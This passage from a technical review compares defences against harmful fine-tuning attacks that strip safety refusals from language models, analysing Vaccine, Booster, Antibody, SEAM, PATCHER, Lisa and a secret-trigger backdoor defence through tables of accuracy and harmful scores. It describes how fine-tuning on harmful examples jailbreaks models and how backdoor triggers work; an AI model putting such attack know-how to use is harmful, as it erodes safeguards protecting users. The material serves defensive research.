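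The last column is hard to reconcile with the drift theory. At $\rho = 1$ the model keeps almost all of its fit to the safety data, with a loss close to that at $\rho = 5$, yet its harmful score is hardly better than that of plain fine-tuning. Retaining a fit to the safety data is apparently not enough to make a model refuse new harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the calculated perturbation with random Gaussian noise. Noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 53.6 and an accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for Vaccine at $\rho = 2$. Much stronger noise reduced the harmful score to 16.6 but also reduced accuracy to 46.6%, worse than guessing between two labels. The direction of the perturbation matters, because random noise lowers task accuracy at strengths well below those needed to preserve the model's refusals.

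A faster version of Vaccine calculates a perturbation only once every $\tau$ steps. With $\tau = 100$, it took almost no extra time and had 95.2% accuracy and a harmful score of 51.0, compared with 94.4% and 59.2 for plain fine-tuning. If this result holds, nearly all of Vaccine's protection comes without any loss of accuracy. However, the harmful score was still only 53.2 with $\tau = 10{,}000$, and the alignment stage lasted about 20,000 steps. Under the published algorithm, only two of those steps had a perturbation, which can hardly account for a score 6 points lower than plain fine-tuning's. Either the perturbation stayed in place between calculations, or differences of several points between runs are partly noise.

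### The later test on Mistral-7B

For the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues ran Vaccine as one of the rivals to their new defence. The user data had 10% harmful examples. On Mistral-7B the results were very different from those of the original paper:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | Vaccine accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Vaccine harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
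| SST-2 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 12.2 | 51.2 | 46.3 |
| AG News | 91.9 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| GSM8K | 24.3 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 45.6 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 33.0 |

A loss this large cannot be due to chance, even on the AlpacaEval test, which has only 122 questions. On average, the model's accuracy fell by 17 points, while its harmful score fell by 5.

Other models in the same paper lost much less accuracy. Averaged over harmful ratios up to 0.3, Llama-2-7B fell from 22.1% to 19.1% on GSM8K and from 95.3% to 94.5% on SST-2 with Vaccine. OPT-2.7B stayed at just under 7% on GSM8K, a task it had barely learned. But Llama-2-7B also lost a lot of accuracy when at least half of its SST-2 data was harmful. At *p* = 0.7, its accuracy was 89.3% with plain fine-tuning and 67.8% with Vaccine, and Vaccine did not make the model any safer.

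### An inherent cost, or the wrong settings?

The Mistral results may mean that the loss of task accuracy is inherent in the method. Fine-tuning teaches a task by changing embeddings, and Vaccine trains the model to produce the same answers when its embeddings change. Vaccine's training prompts are all harmful, but the same layers process every other prompt, so the model may become harder to fine-tune in general.

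Alternatively, $\rho$ may have been too large for Mistral. It is an absolute length, and the typical size of embeddings varies between models, so a perturbation that is mild for Llama could be severe for Mistral. The Lisa paper's description of Vaccine gives no value for $\rho$ and mentions no retuning. The Llama results show that too large a value can lower accuracy by several points.

Three other papers from 2024, with overlapping authors, help distinguish between the two explanations. In *Antidote*, which proposes a post-hoc repair, Vaccine lowered Mistral-7B's SST-2 accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.0%. The learning rate for the user's fine-tuning was ten times higher than in the Lisa paper. A large loss on Mistral is therefore avoidable. But the harmful score was 80.6 with Vaccine and 80.3 without it, so the experiment doesn't show that Vaccine can protect Mistral without a large loss of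 accuracy.

The same paper varied the learning rate on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B:

| Learning rate | Plain accuracy (%) | Vaccine accuracy (%) | Plain harmful score | Vaccine harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 52.8 | 46.5 |
| 0.000001 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| 0.00001 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| 0.0001 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| 0.001 | 23.3 | 25.8 | 79.8 | 77.5 |

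At the two lowest rates, Vaccine reduced both accuracy and the harmful score. At higher rates, it did not reduce accuracy but improved safety little or not at all. This pattern suggests that Vaccine slows all learning, harmful or not, and that enough training overcomes this effect. If so, the loss of accuracy is partly inherent to the method.

*Booster* (2024), which introduces another alignment-stage defence, provides better evidence that strong models can keep both accuracy and some protection. Its experiments used the same low learning rate for user data as the Lisa experiments, but with fewer examples. On Gemma-2-9B, Vaccine lowered SST-2 accuracy from 94.5% to 93.7% and the harmful score from 64.3 to 45.0. On Qwen2-7B, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.6% and the harmful score from 25.5 to 16.8.

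On Llama-2-7B, Vaccine even raised accuracy in most of the *Booster* tests, partly because the baseline was weak. With clean SST-2 data, plain fine-tuning reached only 81.5%, against 90.8% with Vaccine. *Booster* attributes the low baseline to overfitting in ordinary safety training, which left the model still refusing harmless questions after fine-tuning. The gain disappears if a provider can fix the overfitting another way.

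The results suggest that the 12-point loss on SST-2 was a failure of that particular set-up. The cause may be an unsuitable $\rho$ or the safety training itself, which ran for about 60,000 steps in the Lisa paper, three times as many as in the original experiments, and had already lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by 10.3 points without any perturbation. Huang and colleagues had also found that training sometimes got stuck at a high loss when the learning rate or batch size was wrong, and that Vaccine made this worse. A sweep of $\rho$ on Mistral-7B, with everything else as in the Lisa paper, would show whether $\rho$ was the cause. If a smaller value restored accuracy and still lowered the harmful score, the choice of $\rho$ caused the loss.

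### T-Vaccine: perturbing only some layers

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether every layer needs a perturbation. Perturbing all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B gave a harmful score of 23.8, while perturbing only about the first 20 gave 14.6. The last ten layers had the smallest gradients on harmful data, so gradient size seemed a good guide to whether perturbing a layer would help.

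Their method, T-Vaccine, works as follows. Every 200 steps, the training program computes the length $s_l$ of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers. It then picks eight layers at random for each step, favouring those with large gradients:

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

Only those eight layers receive perturbations and weight updates in that step. The others stay frozen, which reduces memory use from 34.3 to 23.5 GB, low enough to fit on a consumer graphics card. Unlike Vaccine, the method needs harmful answers, but 200 examples are enough.

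The experiments also retested Vaccine at $\rho = 2$. These are the SST-2 results for Llama-2-7B with 1,000 user examples:

| Harmful ratio | Plain accuracy (%) | Vaccine accuracy (%) | T-Vaccine accuracy (%) | Harmful scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 14.4, 9.2, 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 30.9, 23.8, 15.0 |
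| 0.2 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 71.9, 45.7, 30.3 |
| 0.4 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 79.2, 59.9, 48.3 |
| Average | 94.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 39.5, 28.0, 19.8 |

Vaccine lost at least 2.6 points of accuracy at every harmful ratio here, more than the maximum loss of 1.8 in the original paper. Liu and colleagues emphasise that T-Vaccine is slightly more accurate than Vaccine, but the 0.4-point difference is well within the noise. Compared with plain fine-tuning, T-Vaccine loses 2.5 points on average. A customer with clean data loses 2.8 points and gets almost no safety benefit, since the harmful score was already 1.0.

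The safety gains are much larger than in the original Vaccine paper, and they extend to harder tasks. On GSM8K, Vaccine and T-Vaccine both lowered accuracy by about a fifth, from 17.6% with plain fine-tuning to 14.0%, but the harmful score fell from 69.7 to 34.3 with Vaccine and to 18.0 with T-Vaccine. On AG News, accuracy fell from 89.2% with plain fine-tuning to 86.4% with Vaccine and 86.8% with T-Vaccine.

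On other models, T-Vaccine lowered SST-2 accuracy by 4.2 points for Gemma-2-2B, 3.0 for Vicuna-7B and 0.2 for Qwen2-7B. There was little harmful behaviour to prevent in Qwen2-7B, whose harmful score was only 2.6 after plain fine-tuning. Vaccine, with $\rho$ fixed at 2, lowered accuracy by at most 3.8 points on each of the four models, which is further evidence that the Mistral result was unusual.

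It is less clear how much of T-Vaccine's benefit comes from the perturbation. When Liu and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 1 to 6, the harmful score varied between 10.6 and 19.8 with no trend, and at $\rho = 1$ it was already 14.8. Freezing most of the layers at each step may therefore account for part of the benefit. Training with the same layer sampling and $\rho = 0$ would show how much.

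## Other ways of hardening a model before it is fine-tuned

Vaccine trains the model only on safe answers. Most later alignment-stage defences also use harmful prompts with harmful answers, which let the provider simulate an attack during safety training. Booster and Antibody use this simulation to make each harmful example in a user's data change the model less. RepNoise, TAR, SEAM and PATCHER are designed to make training on harmful data fail altogether, which could also stop training on harmless data from working.

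In the papers that introduce them, these defences rarely lower task accuracy much, and Booster and Antibody often raise it. But some of the gains probably come from comparison with weak reference runs. Booster lowered arithmetic accuracy by at least half when other researchers tested it with LoRA on a small model.

### Booster: weakening a simulated harmful step

Let $f(w)$ be the loss on safety data and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful prompts with harmful answers. A low $h$ means that the model readily gives harmful answers. The training objective in *Booster* is

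$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The second $h$ is the harmful loss after one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it fastest, so the bracket measures how much a one-step attack reduces that loss. For a small step, this reduction is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$. The penalty therefore favours weights where the gradient on harmful data is small, so a harmful example in a user's data produces a smaller update.

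Each training step needs three gradients, one on safety data, one on harmful data, and one on harmful data after the simulated attack. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54. The user's fine-tuning is unchanged.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, 5,000 examples each of safety data and harmful data, and 1,000 user examples (700 for AlpacaEval), of which 10% were harmful:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | Booster accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Booster harmful score |
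|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 93.2 | −0.1 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| AG News | 85.9 | 87.2 | −1.3 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 15.2 | 17.1 | −1.9 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 45.7 | 45.2 | 0.5 | 40.7 | 36.7 |

All four accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance. On SST-2, Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 points of accuracy while its harmful score fell from 64.3 to 11.2. Qwen2-7B gained 0.8 points, and its harmful score fell from 25.5 to 1.6.

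Averaged over five harmful ratios, Booster raised Llama's SST-2 accuracy by 2.6 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from clean data, where plain fine-tuning reached 81.5% and Booster 92.9%. Over the other four ratios, the average gain was 0.5 points. Replacing 5% of the clean data with harmful examples raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning to 91.7%. This fits the paper's conjecture about unwanted refusals left over from safety training, since the harmful examples would have removed those refusals along with the useful ones.

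Booster's protection weakens as users fine-tune on more data. With 2,500 examples, the harmful score was 50.9, compared with 75.3 for plain fine-tuning. The protection is also sensitive to $\alpha$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than with no defence, while SST-2 accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 92.7%.

### Antibody: a second defence during fine-tuning

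Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine a similar penalty in safety training with a change to the user's fine-tuning. They look for a flat region of the harmful loss, where no nearby weights have a much lower loss:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

They estimate the minimum with a single gradient step of length $\rho$, which turns this into Booster's penalty. The difference is that Booster multiplies the penalty by a constant, whereas Antibody recalculates the multiplier at every step:

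$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}^\top \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on safety data, and $a_t$ sets the minimum progress towards flatness. If the ordinary safety update already makes that much progress, $\lambda_t$ is zero. Otherwise, it is just large enough to make up the difference.

During the user's fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example in a batch its own weight. It compares the probability of the target answer $y_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$:

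$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and small weights. With $\tau = 1$, the value used in the experiments, two examples with scores of 2 and −1 would get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Another term in the safety training keeps refusals likely after a simulated harmful step, so that harmful examples still get small weights if the model begins to drift.

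The experiments used 20% harmful data and averaged three seeds, except for AlpacaEval, which had one:

| Model | Task | Plain accuracy (%) | Antibody accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Antibody harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 92.7 | 93.6 | −0.9 | 36.3 | 1.5 |
| | AG News | 85.4 | 87.3 | −1.9 | 34.6 | 1.2 |
| | GSM8K | 10.9 | 15.1 | −4.2 | 23.9 | 1.2 |
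| | AlpacaEval | 61.4 | 58.1 | 3.3 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | SST-2 | 93.3 | 94.3 | −1.0 | 33.9 | 0.8 |
| | AG News | 85.8 | 87.2 | −1.5 | 31.0 | 0.7 |
| | GSM8K | 64.7 | 67.3 | −2.6 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 94.1 | 94.3 | −0.2 | 40.8 | 11.3 |
| | AG News | 84.5 | 85.8 | −1.3 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| | GSM8K | 56.7 | 57.4 | −0.7 | 32.1 | 0.9 |

Antibody reduces task accuracy only on AlpacaEval, the most open-ended task, where it also protects least. With 105 test questions, a drop this size could easily be due to chance. The weighting also slows each customer's fine-tuning, which took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

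### Why Antibody can beat plain fine-tuning

Antibody's gain over plain fine-tuning on GSM8K was nearly as large with clean data (3.6 points, from 12.2% to 15.8%) as with 20% harmful data (4.2 points). Nguyen and colleagues argue that the weights improve task learning by shifting each update from harmful examples to harmless ones. Since clean data contain no harmful examples, this seems to explain little of the gain.

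They also added the parts of the method one at a time, again on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 10.9 | 23.9 |
| Flatness penalty in safety training | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| The same, plus weights during fine-tuning | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus the refusal term (full Antibody) | 15.1 | 1.2 |

The weights lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, so the gain comes from the changes to safety training. Booster, which does not change the user's fine-tuning, gained 5.4 points in the same experiments and beat Antibody on GSM8K with all three models.

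The weights probably do not act as a higher learning rate. They add up to 1 in each batch, as equal weights would. If they removed the harmful fifth of a batch, each remaining example would count 25% more, but this effect disappears with clean data. The optimiser, AdamW, also cancels most of any uniform increase because it scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. The weights may even slow learning. They grow exponentially with the score, so a few examples that the model already answers well can dominate a batch.

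Safety training could still affect how fast the model learns at a given learning rate, and a comparison between the two papers supports this. Both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples for 20 passes at the same learning rate, but the *Booster* experiments used smaller batches and so made more updates. These are the GSM8K results with 10% harmful data:

| Experiments | Updates | Plain accuracy (%) | Booster accuracy (%) | Booster's gain (points) |
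|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,250 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
| *Booster* | 2,000 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 1.9 |

With more updates, plain fine-tuning closes most of the gap. The two sets of experiments also differ in their harmful data and other details, so the extra updates may not fully explain this. But the result suggests that plain fine-tuning stopped before the model had learned as much as it could, and that a flatter harmful loss mainly put the model ahead early in training. Tuning the learning rate and number of updates separately for each method would show whether this is right. Nguyen and colleagues varied both settings, but they report only the harmful scores from those runs.

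Antibody's gain on GSM8K with Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores at this level on 1,000 questions is about 2.9 points, and Antibody beat plain fine-tuning at all six ratios of harmful data. Each of the other gains is small enough to be chance, though Antibody scored higher in all nine comparisons outside AlpacaEval.

The conjecture about unwanted refusals fits GSM8K less well than SST-2. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 12.2% to 10.5% as the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.25. If plain fine-tuning had left the model refusing arithmetic questions, adding harmful data should have raised accuracy, as it did on SST-2. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would test the conjecture directly.

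### Making harmful training fail

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which users could fine-tune for harmless tasks but not easily for harmful ones. Two methods from 2024 had similar aims for large language models. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the model's embeddings of harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less harmful information to recover. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, adapts the 2023 method. During safety training, it simulates a many-step fine-tuning attack, checks whether the attacked model still prefers refusals, and updates the original weights to improve the result. A second term in the training objective preserves ordinary abilities.

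Neither did well in later tests. In the *Booster* experiments, RepNoise changed accuracy by less than a point on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.8 points, but it did little for safety. Llama's harmful score on SST-2 fell only from 33.7 to 32.1, and Qwen2-7B's rose from 25.5 to 33.9.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the whole model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary harmless data. SEAM minimises

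$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker has to train for longer. The second, $L_{\text{up}}$, is the loss on refusals to the same prompts. The third pushes the gradient of the harmful loss, $g_a$, and the gradient of the harmless loss, $g_b$, in opposite directions. An attacker's update of $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\, g_a^\top g_b$. This change is positive when the gradients point in opposite directions, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks. A user with harmless data follows $-g_b$ instead, which still lowers the harmless loss.

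Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 harmful examples and no harmless ones. Their harmfulness score is the average output of a classifier, not the percentage of answers that it flags. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model scored 47.3 and the model defended with SEAM scored 2.6. At the highest, they scored 79.5 and 0.0, but the SEAM model's average on four tests of general ability had fallen from about 51% to 27%, and its answers were strings of unconnected words. Fifty passes over 10,000 harmless examples did not repair a model in this state.

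*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks cheaper. TAR computes a new attack for every update. PATCHER trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and reuses it for 1,000 updates of

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

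Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safety data. The model must refuse harmful requests both before and after the simulated attack. PATCHER repeats this cycle 15 times and takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Simulated attacks of only 50 steps gave little protection.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 800 GSM8K problems and 200 harmful examples. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that a judge model gives the worst of five ratings. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the rate was 51% with plain fine-tuning, 21% with PATCHER and 88% with TAR. The TAR run was much shorter than usual, which may explain why it did worse than no defence. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers used the weights released by TAR's developers, and the rate was 74% with TAR and 77% with plain fine-tuning.

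PATCHER's measured safety benefit depends heavily on the judge model. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, which agreed reasonably well with one student's labels. With four other judge models, plain fine-tuning scored between 14% and 22%, and PATCHER was only 3 to 6 points better, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### Harmless fine-tuning of a hardened model

SEAM has the most direct evidence that users can still train the model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without it on four harmless tasks:

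| Task | Without SEAM (%) | With SEAM (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | −0.4 |
| AG News | 90.0 | 89.7 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 18.8 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.4 | 43.7 | −3.3 |

The loss on GSM8K is 8% of the undefended score, but a loss that size could be due to chance even on the benchmark's full test set of 1,319 questions. After also training on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model refused 8% of safe prompts, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

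A careless user's data might contain some harmful examples, which could in theory trigger the self-destruction. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing harmful examples into Alpaca. Even at a harmful ratio of 0.2, the defended model's general ability was 50.8%, against 51.5% for the undefended model, and its harmfulness score was 9.5, against 76.6. This suggests that such data does little damage to the model, but it doesn't show whether the model learns its task as well. Because the gradients are opposed, each harmful example in a batch partly cancels the effect of the harmless ones, so learning may slow down before any damage is visible.

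SEAM lowers a model's general ability before any user trains it, and the loss was larger on most of the newer models tested. General ability fell by 0.8 points on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B, but by 2.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.8 on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The four task results above come from one of the two models that lost least.

RepNoise also reached 90.3% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data in the *Booster* experiments, compared with 81.5% for plain fine-tuning. However, the 81.5% comes from the same weak reference run that made Booster look better by comparison.

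For PATCHER, the results depend on how the user trains. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the model reached 29.6% on GSM8K, and the researchers found that PATCHER preserved accuracy compared with plain fine-tuning. They then repeated the experiment with LoRA, still with 20% harmful data:

| LoRA rank and learning rate | Plain accuracy (%) | Booster accuracy (%) | PATCHER accuracy (%) | Attack success rates (%), in the same order |
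|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 0.00001 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 1.3, 0.4, 0.7 |
| 32, 0.00005 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 67.5, 62.7, 61.0 |
| 128, 0.00001 | 16.0 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 8.9, 12.0, 10.3 |
| 128, 0.00005 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 73.9, 74.2, 63.3 |

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* describes PATCHER's 16.6% and 20.0% as a considerable degradation from 29.6%. It suggests that a model trained to withstand changes in its weights may need larger changes than LoRA can make to learn a task. But plain fine-tuning with LoRA also reached only 16.0%. Compared with that result, PATCHER loses no accuracy, and it gains at least 4 points in three of the four settings. The accuracy of plain fine-tuning also fell sharply at the higher learning rate, which suggests that this run was a weak reference too.

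Booster lost between 6.6 and 11.7 points, or half to three-quarters of the plain score, and made the model almost no safer. This contradicts the GSM8K gains in the two earlier sets of experiments. A higher learning rate lowered Booster's accuracy further, though it should have helped if the model were merely resisting small updates.

It seems likelier that this Booster run failed more generally. After fine-tuning on harmful data mixed with either Alpaca or a set of coding instructions, the Booster model scored about 14% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it had probably lost the ability to answer in the required format. After the same two kinds of fine-tuning, PATCHER scored 41.9% and 29.8% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% and 26.0% for plain fine-tuning. TAR scored lower than plain fine-tuning, at 27.7% and 22.8%, but did better on IFEval, which tests whether a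 model follows explicit instructions.

Booster failed even though the researchers had tuned its settings for this model rather than simply reusing those from Llama-2-7B. A provider considering Booster would need to test both harmless fine-tuning and general ability on its own model, using the adapter ranks and learning rates it offers customers.

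## Adding safety examples during fine-tuning

The simplest defence after a customer uploads data is to mix safety examples into it, so that the model is trained to refuse harmful requests as well as to do the customer's task correctly.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data lowers task accuracy by two points or less in most experiments. Its effect on safety varies much more, depending on the examples. It can prevent nearly all the damage or leave the model less safe than it would be with no defence. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which tests of task accuracy rarely detect. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and training on user data, and limits how far the weights move in each turn. It protects Llama-2-7B better than simple mixing does, but lowers its arithmetic accuracy by about a fifth.

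### How much safety data a model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a model into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe answer, usually a refusal. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B on the mixture.

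Answers became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. General ability hardly changed:

| Safety examples | Share of training data | BoolQ (%) | PIQA (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

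BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The AlpacaEval test had 300 prompts, so differences of four points could be due to chance.

The same models became worse at recognising harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 safe prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of the prompts as if they were unsafe. Scores on the three benchmarks in the table did not show this problem. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

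The form of the examples mattered too. Training on harmful questions protected less well against harmful instructions than training on instructions did.

LLaMA-7B had no safety training, so this experiment shows that a little safety data can teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't test whether that data can preserve existing refusals. Other researchers have since used the method, under the name SafeInstr, to protect models that already refuse.

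### VLGuard: the same idea for images and text

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that accept images. It has about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs for 2,000 images. A provider can mix it into the training data or train on it afterwards. In the second case, the researchers add some ordinary data to prevent over-refusal. They report that either approach leaves the model about as helpful as before, or slightly more so.

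The researchers also tested whether filtering out harmful training examples could replace adding safety examples. LLaVA is a model built by training the language model Vicuna on images and text. Vicuna complied with 9.5% of a set of unsafe text prompts and LLaVA with 26.5%. When the researchers retrained LLaVA without the harmful examples that a classifier had found in its training data, it still complied with 22.5%. Most of the increase therefore remained after filtering, though the classifier probably missed some harmful examples.

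For the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues adapted VLGuard to text by mixing 1,000 safety examples into 5,000 user examples. SST-2 accuracy, averaged over five proportions of harmful data, was 95.3% both with and without the defence. The harmful score fell only from 48.3 to 43.3.

This version of mixing did not reduce accuracy on SST-2, but it also gave little protection. The safety examples came from data that the model had already trained on for 30 epochs during safety training, which had reduced its loss on them to almost zero. Examples with such low loss produce small gradients, so they may have had little influence until the user's data began to undo the refusals.

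### Backdoor Enhanced Alignment: a secret prompt

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that a trigger activates, and an attacker can install one with a small number of poisoned examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, use the same mechanism to make a few safety examples more effective.

The provider generates a secret string $s$ of 150 random tokens and puts it in front of every safety example, but not in front of the user's examples. Training then minimises

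$$-\sum_{i \in \text{user}} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) \; - \sum_{j \in \text{safety}} \log p(y_j \mid s \,\Vert\, x_j; \theta)$$

where $s \,\Vert\, x_j$ means the string followed by the prompt. The model learns to associate the string with safe answers. After training, the provider adds the string to the system prompt of every conversation. Users never see it, and its randomness makes it hard to guess.

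After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 94.9% with no defence. Mixing in 11 safety examples lowered the rate to 34.9%, and adding the secret string to them lowered it to 3.6%. Leaving the string out after training raised the rate to 26.2%, which means much of the protection depends on it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 60.0% with simple mixing and 14.9% with the string.

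They then tested two user tasks, each with 1,000 task examples and 100 harmful ones. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, as a percentage:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain | Simple mixing | Secret prompt | Attack success rates (%): plain, mixing, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 26 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 72.0, 22.6, 10.6 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 16 | 95 | 92 | 91 | 55.6, 14.6, 6.9 |

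The secret prompt keeps 91% of the gain on summaries and 95% on queries. On queries, simple mixing accounts for three of the four points lost. The last point may be lost because the model learns the task without the secret prompt but performs it with the prompt in place. It may also be noise, since the test set has only 200 examples.

Word overlap probably understates the loss on queries, because a query with one wrong column name has nearly all the right words but still fails. Counting the queries that return the right result would be a better test.

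Hsiung and colleagues tested both methods on eight versions of Llama-2-7B with different amounts and kinds of safety training. SafeInstr added safety data equal to 3% of the user's data, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment added 1%. These are the average harmful scores:

| User's data | Plain | SafeInstr | Secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 43.5 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.4 | 26.7 | 12.1 |

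On average, neither defence changed the summary score by more than 0.3 points, or the MT-Bench rating after Alpaca by more than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The scores are given to two decimal places, but all 32 differences between a defended model's score and the plain score are exact multiples of 0.1. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The researchers may have recorded rounded changes instead of scores, but either way the figures are weak evidence about small losses.

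### Lisa: taking turns, with a limit on movement

Let $f(w)$ be the loss on safety data and $h(w)$ the loss on the user's data. The aim is to minimise $f(w) + h(w)$, so that the model does well on both. Huang and colleagues first tried alternating between $K_1$ training steps on safety data and $K_2$ steps on user data.

The effect of alternation on the harmful score depended on the split between safety steps and user steps. On SST-2 with 10% harmful data, plain fine-tuning had a harmful score of 51.6. Alternation lowered it to 37.3 with 900 safety steps and 100 user steps per cycle, to 46.0 with 500 of each, and to 48.4 with 100 safety steps and 900 user steps. The last split was the cheapest for the provider, which has to pay for the extra computation in safety steps, but it gave the least protection.

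Huang and colleagues blame what they call excess drift. During a long turn on user data, the weights move towards a point that suits only that data, and a short safety turn can't bring them back. They measured the least weight movement between turns, and the lowest loss on safety data, when the safety turns were long.

Lisa adds a penalty, called a proximal term, for moving away from the weights at the start of each turn. Suppose that a cycle starts at weights $w_0$. The safety turn looks for the weights $w_1$ that minimise

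$$f(w_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w_1 - w_0\|^2$$

The user's turn then starts from $w_1$ and looks for the weights $w_2$ that minimise

$$h(w_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w_2 - w_1\|^2$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the $\rho$ in Vaccine. To see the effect, suppose that a user turn runs until it reaches its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so

$$w_2 - w_1 = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla h(w_2)$$

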